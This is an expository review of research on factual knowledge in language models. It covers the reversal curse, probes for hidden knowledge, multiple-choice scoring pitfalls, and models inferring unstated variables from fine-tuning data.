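Each model answered every question eight times, and another model marked the replies as correct, incorrect, partly correct or impossible to grade. A question's grade is the share of correct replies among those marked correct or incorrect. A fact counts as encoded if it has a grade above 0.5 on one of the two encoding tasks, which are continuing the source paragraph and answering a question placed at its end. It counts as known if it has a grade above 0.5 on each of the four free questions.

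The rule deliberately makes knowledge harder to show than encoding. Suppose a model is asked each question eight times. It answers both direct questions correctly every time, one reverse question correctly six times and the other four times. The last grade is exactly 0.5, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the model doesn't count as knowing the fact, although it answered 26 of 32 correctly. Calderon and colleagues tried other thresholds, which changed the exact percentages but not the main findings.

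They also tested each model with "thinking", their term for any intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Some of the models have special training for this, and the others wrote a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
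| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Larger models had encoded far more facts, but GPT-5 still could not recall roughly a third of the facts it had encoded unless it could think first. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-read pages and 63.3% of those from the least-read.

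Among encoded facts, GPT-5 passed both direct questions 82.9% of the time and both reverse questions 74% of the time. Of the 13 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. But in multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it when the question reverses the order seen in training. They compare this to the "feeling of knowing" in people, who often predict correctly that they would recognise an answer they can't recall.

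Thinking added 19 points to GPT-5's score on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from nine points to two. In the models with special training, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded. For GPT-5, 33.7% of all facts were encoded but not directly known, and thinking recovered about 64% of these, or 21.5% of all facts.

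Thinking might make replies more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. Calderon and colleagues tested this by counting how often a model was right on nearly every attempt, which extra variety wouldn't improve. The models with special training became more consistent, so luck can't explain their gains. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to think, were right at least once more often but right nearly every time less often, so thinking seems mostly to have made their replies more varied.

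### Is the reversal curse a failure of recall?

The results of Calderon and colleagues support the view that the information needed for a reverse answer is often in the weights. The researchers also make the stronger claim that the model has an association from the second entity to the first but can't access it. They reason that a model without this association should struggle with reverse questions in any format. But listing the options lets the model work forward from each one, so we should expect good recognition even if training had created only the forward association.

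The invented facts of Lin and colleagues allow a check because the order of training is known. Recognition of reversed facts was good in one group and close to guessing in the other. If the models had learned a two-way association and failed only in free recall, recognition should have been good in both groups. Good recognition therefore does not generally imply a two-way association. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that much larger models would behave the same way.

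Another of their experiments supports this. They trained Llama 2 7B with a method that hides some tokens and has the model fill them in using the text on both sides. On name-first facts, the accuracy of its free answers to reversed questions rose from 0.3% to 92.1%, so it had learned to go from description to name. But it chose the right name from four options 55.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% after ordinary training. The training settings also differed, so the drop itself means little. Still, if recognising a name depended on a backward association, adding one should have improved the model's choices.

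Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal representations of models that could answer in both directions after similar training. They looked for a consistent step from a fact's representation to that of its reverse, but a simple classifier could not distinguish that step from a step to some other stored fact. This gives no support to the idea that one two-way entry serves both questions, though it doesn't rule out a more complicated connection.

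Real facts also raise a problem that invented ones avoid, because the training data may state them in both orders. Calderon and colleagues decide which question is direct by the order of the entities in one Wikipedia paragraph. But if a page on Oasis mentions the Boardwalk club and the club's page mentions Oasis, a model trained on both pages has also been trained on the order that the "reverse" question uses.

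*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments on facts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy almost identical. The paper attributes reversal failures to the order of the training text, not to a failure to understand that one relation is the inverse of another. The nine-point gap in GPT-5 is much smaller than the roughly 90-point gap that Lin and colleagues found on invented name-first facts, although the two studies score answers differently. Exposure to both orders is one natural explanation for the smaller gap, and it would also make reverse questions easy to recognise.

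The multiple-choice questions may favour the reverse direction. One example in WikiProfile asks for the band that bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that has never heard of Paterson can rule out Friends Again, because the question names it as the earlier band, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. Reverse questions also often need extra details to have only one answer. One question about a film that opened at the 18th Rome Film Festival also names the director, so a model may pick the right film because it knows the director's work, without knowing where the film opened. It isn't clear how many of the questions have such clues.

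Calderon and colleagues checked for some other biases. Looking only at encoded facts might favour the direct direction, because the encoding tasks and the direct questions have the same entity as their answer. They found the same pattern when they included every fact, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. These checks show that the gap in free answers is real, but not whether a model that picks the right option has stored the backward association or is recalling the fact forward from each option.

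The gains from thinking are ambiguous in the same way. A model asked who played a first gig at the Boardwalk can make its own list of options by writing down some Manchester bands, then recall where each one started and stop at Oasis. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model reach a stored fact, because their facts need no chain of reasoning and because thinking recovered far more encoded facts than unencoded ones. Working through candidates would also fit both observations, since it succeeds only if the weights store the forward fact, from band to venue.

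So the reversal curse is a failure of recall in the sense that the trained fact is present and a different question can bring it out. The multiple-choice results don't show that the model has also learned the fact in reverse. A better test on natural facts would need open models with searchable training data, so that researchers could pick facts that occur in only one order. It would first compare the probability of the right name with that of other names, and then show the options.

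### Wrong options and their order

A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as much as on the right one. If three of the four names in a test had never appeared in the fine-tuning data, a model could choose the right one because it was the only familiar name. Drawing all the names from one training group, as Lin and colleagues did, removes that clue. Equally familiar and suitable options are harder to find for real facts. Calderon and colleagues asked a language model for options of the same type and theme. This rules out absurd choices, but a model can still find the answer by elimination, as the Friends Again example shows.

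Models can also favour a position in the list, such as option A. Suppose a model knows 40% of the facts and chooses A whenever it doesn't know. If A is right on a quarter of the remaining questions, the model scores 55%. If A is right on half of them, it scores 70% without knowing any more.

Shuffling the options prevents this. In WikiProfile, each position held the right answer in exactly two of the eight attempts at a question, so a model that always chose A would get two right and fail. But shuffling doesn't remove a preference for an option's content. A model that always chooses the most famous band will choose the same one in every order. If the four bands are equally likely to be right, it will pass about a quarter of the questions on both wordings. A model that guesses afresh each time has only about a 3% chance of getting more than four out of eight right.

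### Option letters and written answers

Many multiple-choice tests score a model using only the probabilities for the first token of its reply. The tester lists options labelled A to D and counts whichever letter is most likely as the model's choice. This is quick and needs no program to interpret the reply. But a chat model may start its reply with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the most likely letter may then differ from the option it would go on to choose.

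In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on six chat models. They told the models to answer MMLU exam questions with only a single letter, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply.

| Model | Share of questions with a different choice | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of likeliest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
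| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The averages hide most of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B made a different choice on half of the questions, even though its two accuracies are only six percentage points apart. Mixtral's accuracies are nearly equal, but its choices still differ on one question in eleven. This matters for trained facts because a tester may want to know which facts a model has learned, not just how many.

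Refusals account for some of the difference. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the MMLU subject on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero, but the letter probabilities still produced a choice. The prompt can also distort the letter probabilities. On 414 survey questions about public issues, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a sample of the format that ended with "Answer: C". C was then the most likely letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when they told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread much more evenly, so the sample had mainly changed the probability of the first token.

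They also shuffled the survey options ten times and measured how much each model's choices varied. Written answers were more consistent for five of the six models, all but Mixtral. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in Mistral, whose letters and text agreed. All of these models are now old. Wang and colleagues found fewer mismatches between letters and written answers in larger models, so the rates for current models may be much lower. A tester can check a model's rate by reading a sample of its replies.

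When a tester does need probabilities, scoring the whole answer avoids dependence on the first token. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested whether models can detect that someone has reduced the numerical precision of their weights. It compared the log-probabilities of whole candidate answers of equal length.

Their tests had different numbers of options, so they put the scores on one scale with a correction for chance. If q is the accuracy expected from guessing, then:

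corrected accuracy = (accuracy − q) / (1 − q)

After this correction, a model that guesses gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. For Llama 3 8B in the experiment of Lin and colleagues, the correction lowers the 78.3% on reversed name-first facts to 71.1%, and the 31.4% on forward description-first facts to 8.5%. It assumes that a model which doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among all the options. If the model could always rule out one of the four options, q would be a third and the 78.3% would become about 67.5%.

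## Answers a model holds but does not produce

A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer, so it doesn't test whether the model can produce that answer unaided. A tester can check this, even when greedy decoding returns something else, by sampling many replies to the same question and looking for the right answer among them.

### Asking the same question many times

If each sampled reply is right with probability p, the chance of at least one right reply in n samples is:

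P(at least one right reply) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the invented film director example, the right name had a probability of 0.004. It would appear at least once in ten samples about 4% of the time, and at least once in 1,000 samples about 98% of the time. An answer with a probability of 0.0005 would appear in 1,000 samples only about 39% of the time. So an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.003, but it could still be several times more likely than the other names in its set.

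Counting any success also gives credit for guessing. A model that picks at random from 30 names will give the right one at least once in ten tries about 29% of the time. The result means little unless the tester knows how often a wrong name from the same set appears.

Rewording a question is another way to give a model several attempts. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini reword questions from four benchmarks, discarded rewordings that failed automatic checks for a change in meaning, and tested 13 models with greedy decoding. They report the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on its knowledge, and the share it answers correctly in every wording. The two scores can differ widely even for a model that knows nothing. A model that guessed independently among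 four equally likely answers for each of five wordings would be right at least once on 76% of questions and every time on 0.1%.

Average accuracy hides much of this instability. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% of the original questions correctly and 7.1% on average across all wordings. But for 39.8% of the questions, its replies to different wordings fell into at least two of Faghih and colleagues' three categories: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Some of these questions may never have received a correct answer, because answering one wording incorrectly and declining to answer another also counts as inconsistent.

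### The pairwise knowledge score

Gekhman and colleagues avoid waiting for the right answer to appear. They collect candidate answers to a question and calculate the pairwise score:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

The right answers include every wording of the correct one, such as "NYC" and "New York City". The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but their experiment used only one wording of each question to save computation. They call a model's knowledge of a fact perfect if K equals 1, meaning that every right answer scores above every wrong one.

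The definition works with any score. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can use the numbers inside the network. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance variation would explain.

The paper tests three external scores. The first is the probability of the answer given the question. The second normalises this for length by taking the exponential of the average log-probability per token. For the third, called P(True), the model is given the question and a proposed answer and told to reply "A" if the answer is correct and "B" if it is not. The score is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B".

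Their internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The researchers run the model on a question followed by a candidate answer and take the hidden state h from one layer. The probe then computes

probe score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that the score is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The language model's own weights don't change.

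One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
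| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its highest score is 0.465, so a yes-or-no test with a threshold of 0.5 would reject all six candidates, including both right ones. A perfect K therefore shows that the right answers score higher than these particular wrong ones, but not that the model's internal states mark them as true.

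### What Gekhman and colleagues found

Gekhman and colleagues evaluated the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 test questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these questions because each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and added the reference answer if it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions.

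A larger model from another family judged which candidate answers were right. A check against human labels showed that this judge missed almost none of the right answers, while exact match would have recognised only 19% to 40% of them, depending on the type of question. The sampling and judging took so much computation that the study used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are now old and small.

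The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which would be a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score throughout, so the models were better at judging proposed answers than at giving correct ones a high probability as replies.

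For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. This share fell to 7.2% after excluding questions where another wording of the right answer had appeared or the reference answer's probability was 0.01 or higher.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose a final answer from the samples. This table gives the accuracy of each method:

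| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| One random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% |
| Sample with the highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |
| At least one right sample | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

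Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point of accuracy over greedy decoding when the probe chose the answer, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3 points. This can happen because accuracy, unlike K, depends only on which candidate is ranked first.

The last row counts the model as successful if any of its sampled answers was right. For Gemma, this figure is more than twice the greedy accuracy, although a single sample was right only 11.3% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right samples were guesses. The row above is closer to a recognition test, because the researchers supplied the right answer when the model had failed to produce it.

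### Does the probe add knowledge of its own?

The probe learns from labelled examples, which raises the objection that it may have learned to answer the questions itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a standard check for this, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The tester trains a second probe on the same hidden states but with random labels, and calculates:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

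If a probe scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones, most of its success could come from its ability to fit arbitrary labels. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the same warning and notes that signals of truthfulness in hidden states transfer poorly between datasets.

Gekhman and colleagues do not report this check, but their design serves much of the same purpose. The probe is linear, so it can only compute a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They trained it on 2,000 questions that did not appear in the test, and it did almost as well with 1,000. For questions about spouses, they made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question. A probe trained this way can't have learned who wrote a book missing from its training questions, so any information about that book must come from the language model.

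Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe using only questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. For each question, they used the greedy reply as the right example and sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely replies more common, until they found a wrong one. If they had instead labeled the model's replies to all questions as right or wrong, most of the right replies would have come from questions the model can answer, and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't. The probe could then have learned to detect whether the model can answer a question, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

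Even with these precautions, the probe could have gained an advantage in other ways. The filters Gekhman and colleagues describe allow the same record label or author to be a right answer in both training and test, so the probe could have learned that some names are right more often than others, while the external scores had no training. Their definition requires the internal score to beat every external one, but they could test only three, and did not include the neutral-phrase correction of Holtzman and colleagues or a classifier trained on the output probabilities. The study therefore shows hidden knowledge relative to three common scores, and a better external score might reduce the gap.

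The selection of candidates also puts the answer probability at a disadvantage. Most of the wrong candidates are the model's own samples, so they tend to be the wrong answers to which it gives the highest probability, while the reference answer is included however improbable it is. This method produces difficult wrong answers, as the researchers intended. But the answer probability will almost always rank an unsampled right answer below them, even if the model gives that answer a far higher probability than an average person's name. This selection affects P(True) less directly, and the 40% gap is a comparison with P(True).

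Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most hidden knowledge is visible in a model's output probabilities. They gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model replied "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

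AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. It resembles K, but compares answers across questions. A probe reached an AUC of 0.964. The gap between the model's raw scores for "YES" and "NO", which can be measured without access to its hidden states, reached 0.887. Validity affected this gap, but "YES" was so far ahead on every problem that the model always answered "YES". Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe had almost no advantage, with an AUC of 0.989 against 0.980 for the gap.

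A misplaced threshold doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding a fixed amount to every score would not change it. The tasks also differ, since the premises of a logic problem are in the prompt, while the model has to recall a book's author from its weights.

Villuri and colleagues also report a result that is more worrying for studies of free answers. A baseline using only ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes of hidden states on new data. Gekhman and colleagues describe no such baseline, so it isn't clear how much their probe gained from the form of the answers, such as whether a name looked like a standard database entry.

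Another control is to train a probe on a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used the hidden states of three models of similar size to predict, from the question alone, whether one of them would answer correctly. A model's own states gave little or no advantage on the full test sets, largely because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of questions in factual tasks. On questions where two models differed, a model's own states did better by about 5% on factual tasks, but not on mathematics. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be how hard a question is, which any capable model can represent. K is less exposed to this problem because it compares candidate answers to the same question. The advantage on factual tasks is also evidence of a modest signal specific to each model's memory of facts.

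Even a perfect probe shows only that someone could extract the answer from the hidden state, not that the model's later layers use it. The model's failure to produce the answer is some evidence that they don't.

### Facts that the question does not bring out

A fact can also be in the weights without appearing in the hidden state when a tester asks about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

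After training on one biography per person, a model predicted the first token of each detail from the preceding text with over 99% accuracy. It could also learn the answers to the fine-tuning questions almost perfectly, but its average accuracy was 9.7% on questions about people left out of fine-tuning. Accuracy was 33% for birth date, which always came straight after the name, and averaged about 5% for the other five details. Larger models and longer training didn't solve the problem.

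The variety of the training text made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on new people's questions |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, with new wording but a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but shuffled | 70% |
| Five, with new wording and shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. They fed the biographies to the trained models and, just before each of the six details, used a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state to predict all the remaining details. For models trained on one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy on the employer was about 2%, close to guessing, until the word immediately before the employer's name, where it rose to almost 100%. For models trained on five varied biographies per person, it was almost 100% from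 the first point, before any of the person's details had appeared.

They conclude that the first kind of model had tied the employer to everything that came before it, learning something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta", so the name alone was not enough to recover the employer. When the wording and order of sentences vary, the name is the only reliable clue, and training links each detail directly to it. In a further test with only a person's name as input, the probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions.

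In the failure that Gekhman and colleagues describe, the model's hidden state contains information that favours the right answer, but the model doesn't produce it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's basic model, by contrast, a question about a person's employer doesn't bring the employer into the hidden state, so a probe doesn't find it there. The fact is still in the weights, since the model completes the person's biography correctly, and it would count as encoded under the test of Calderon and colleagues. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a model never learned a fact, because the prompt may only have lacked the right cue.

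A failed probe is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more flexible classifier might have found the information. Allen-Zhu and Li made small adjustments to the network's main layers as part of the probe, but saw no significant improvement. Fine-tuning failed too, which also suggests that the probe did not just miss the information. Their models had between 124 and 682 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, but they cite later work that found the same effect in Llama 7B.

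Training on other people's biographies can also help a model produce facts it already holds. The researchers added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though each still had only one shuffled biography, because training on the added people had taught the model to link details to names. Including questions about half of the people from the start of training gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even when each person had a single biography in a fixed order.

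### Two entries for one reversed fact

A model trained on a fact in one direction may not store the reverse in its weights. In the simplified network of Ma and colleagues, training on the link from Alice to Bob leaves the link from Bob to Alice at zero. If a real model worked this way, neither sampling nor a probe could recover the reversed fact from the question, and the model would have to learn it separately.

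Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models on text that gave most facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relation is reversible. The test facts appeared only in the forward direction. Accuracy on the reversed questions stayed near zero with ordinary next-token training but rose with two other methods. Masked language modelling hides some tokens and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides. Masked fine-tuning gives an ordinary language model a copy of the sentence with some tokens hidden, followed by the complete sentence, which the model learns to predict.

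The last column shows what happened when the name that the reversed question asks for was never one of the hidden tokens:

| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented animals or objects | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two methods are hard to compare because, except on the three-token facts, they used different models, BERT-Large with 340 million parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The last column shows more clearly that seeing both parts of a fact together was not enough for a model to reverse it unless training also made it predict the name.

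The models had learned more than an association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed the false beginning "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". So they could use the relation correctly in either direction.

To see how the models stored the facts, the researchers recorded activations at the point where the network was about to produce the missing name. They compared each fact with its reverse and with other facts. If a model had stored both directions as one entry, their activations should have been closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts, but they remained far apart. A classifier that looked for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse also failed. After masked fine-tuning, it could not tell a reversed fact from an unrelated one, and after masked language modelling, it mostly confused reversed facts with other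 facts about the same name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence for two separate entries, but it is suggestive rather than conclusive. At the point they measured, a model is about to produce one name in the forward direction and a different name in the reverse direction, so the activations should differ somewhat even if both answers came from a shared entry earlier in the network. Coda-Forno and colleagues also accept that a model that answers correctly in both directions may count as having learned the reversal in its behaviour, however it stores the fact. A high score on reversed questions still can't show that a model has stored one fact that it can use in both directions.

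A last experiment suggests that training a model to predict a name matters even in the forward direction. The researchers trained masked models on forward facts but never hid the second name, so the models never had to predict it. When they asked for that name, in the same order as in training, accuracy was 0%. They point out that fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the answer, so a model may learn to respond to names in questions without learning to produce them.

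## Using a hidden variable and stating it

A model may answer questions that depend on a piece of information without being able to state that information. To study this, researchers train models on data that depend on a hidden variable but never state it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) used sentences such as "The geodesic distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km". City 50337 is Paris, but no training sentence gives its name.

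A trained model uses the hidden variable if it correctly answers questions that depend on it, such as how far City 50337 is from a city missing from the training data, or what food is common in City 50337. It states the variable if it answers "Paris" when the tester asks which city City 50337 is.

A model can predict distances to City 50337 without knowing the city's name. Training might give it the equivalent of a latitude and longitude for City 50337, from which it could calculate the distance to any city whose position it knows. To answer "Paris", it must also convert that position into a name, and training never rewards that step. A model might even predict distances without locating the city. If two cities are 150 km apart, their distances from City 50337 can't differ by more than 150 km, so a model that has memorised one distance can estimate the other.

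A model that can state a hidden variable may still be unable to use it. A model trained on the sentence "City 50337 is Paris" could repeat it perfectly but fail to use it when asked what people eat in City 50337 or how far the city is from Sydney.

The two abilities also need different baselines. A tester can measure distance predictions in kilometres of error, but can't interpret a naming score without knowing how often the model would say "Paris" about any unnamed city.

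### Five tasks with hidden variables

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on five tasks and GPT-4 on four of them. No training example asked for a hidden variable directly. The test prompts contained no training examples, and the models could not write a chain of thought.

| Task | Hidden variable | A training example shows | A test of use | A test of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The city behind a code number | One distance or compass direction | Choose a common food in the city | Name the city |
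| Coins | A coin's chance of landing heads | One flip | Choose how much to bet on heads | Choose between 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Functions | A rule such as x + 14 | One input and its output | Find an input that gives a certain output | Write the rule in Python |
| Mixture of functions | Two rules with no names | Three inputs and outputs of one rule | Predict the next output | Pick both rules from a list of five |
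| Parity | Whether a named variable is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd | Choose which of two words a program prints | Give the variable's value |

For most questions, their baseline keeps the right answer fixed and changes the question. To test whether a model knows that the function "rkadzu" is x + 14, they measure how often it answers x + 14 when asked about the other functions. If the model always gives one of the 19 rules in the task, this baseline averages 1/19, or about 5%. The untrained model would be too easy to beat on free-response questions, because it usually refuses to answer when asked about an unknown code. They do use it as the baseline for multiple-choice questions about cities.

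In the Locations task, five code numbers stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training data gave distances from each to 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no very short distance could give the answer away. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 km. After 25,225 training examples, GPT-3.5 predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. It named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time, excluding refusals, so the share of all replies that were right may be lower.

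The food questions offered five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, and GPT-3.5 gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% by chance. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on questions about the hidden cities and reduced the distance error to about 180 km. Every prompt stated that the codes stood for real cities, which gave both models some help.

When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 named Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to a preference for famous cities that comes from pretraining, so they used only famous cities in the main experiment. The 56% therefore applies to cities that the model already tends to name.

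In the Coins task, each model learned about four coins, of which two were fair, one was biased towards heads and one was equally biased towards tails. The bias was 0.7 for half of the models and 0.8 for the other half. A person would need at least 122 flips to tell these two values apart with 90% confidence, so no single training example could reveal the bias. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline at identifying which way a coin was biased but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did very well on both.

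Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was good at stating the size of the bias. Every trained model preferred 0.8, whichever value it had trained on. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the strength of this preference was enough to identify the training value for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The hidden value therefore affected how strongly the models preferred 0.8 without changing which option came first.

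The models also learned too strong a bias. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they predicted heads about 97% of the time, and for a 70% coin, about 82%. If a model trained on the 70% coin answers "0.8", that may therefore be a fairly accurate description of its own predictions. Treutlein and colleagues rescored the answers against these learned values, but the result was inconclusive. The multiple-choice scores didn't change, while the free answers scored lower for GPT-3.5 and higher for GPT-4.

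The Functions task used only GPT-3.5. The model could write a correct definition for most of the simple rules but struggled with those that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. Similar rules gave very different results. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often giving x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It did well on x + 883 in a separate experiment with larger numbers, so a rule doesn't have to be common for the model to define it.

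The model could state the rules for many of the functions but could barely combine them. The researchers gave it practice at combining eight of the functions and then tested it on the others. It beat the baseline by only 6 points when it had to feed one function's output into another, and by 20 points when it had to add or subtract two outputs.

GPT-3.5 could also infer an input from an output, although inputs always came before outputs in its training examples. This seems to conflict with the reversal failures that Berglund and colleagues found. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to invert simple arithmetic, whereas a model could not have learned from pretraining which invented person directed an invented film.

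The gap between using a hidden variable and stating it is widest in the mixture task. The training data came from two rules, such as x − 1 and 3x, but never named them or mentioned that there were two. For an input of 10, the model should give 9 and 30 a probability of one half each, and GPT-3.5 learned to make such predictions almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two rules from a list of five, it did poorly, though better than the baseline. A random pair would be correct one time in ten.

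In the Parity task, GPT-3.5 gave the true value of a variable an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and GPT-4 did better. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was better than the 70-billion version at stating a variable's value, but worse at inserting the value into a piece of text and at following a program that depended on it.

GPT-4 did better on the test questions because it was better at applying what it had learned to other kinds of question, not because it had learned the training task better. On Coins, Mixture and Parity, the two models predicted new examples of the training kind about equally well.

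The models seem to have worked out the hidden variables during training rather than when answering. When the researchers put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on them, it did no better than the baseline on Locations, Coins and Parity. Reasoning in writing about the examples might have helped, but the researchers did not let the model do this.

### Repeating the tests on an open model

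The GPT models are now old, and OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the Locations and Functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B, whose weights are public. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

When they trained added weights in every layer, the model showed almost no ability to answer the test questions. When they trained them in just one layer, it did well on the function 3x + 2 for most early and middle layers, and had some success with Tokyo in layers 14 to 16. They think training one layer probably avoids overfitting, in which a model fits the training examples too closely to generalize. A failure on a hidden variable may come from the training method and be weak evidence about the model itself.

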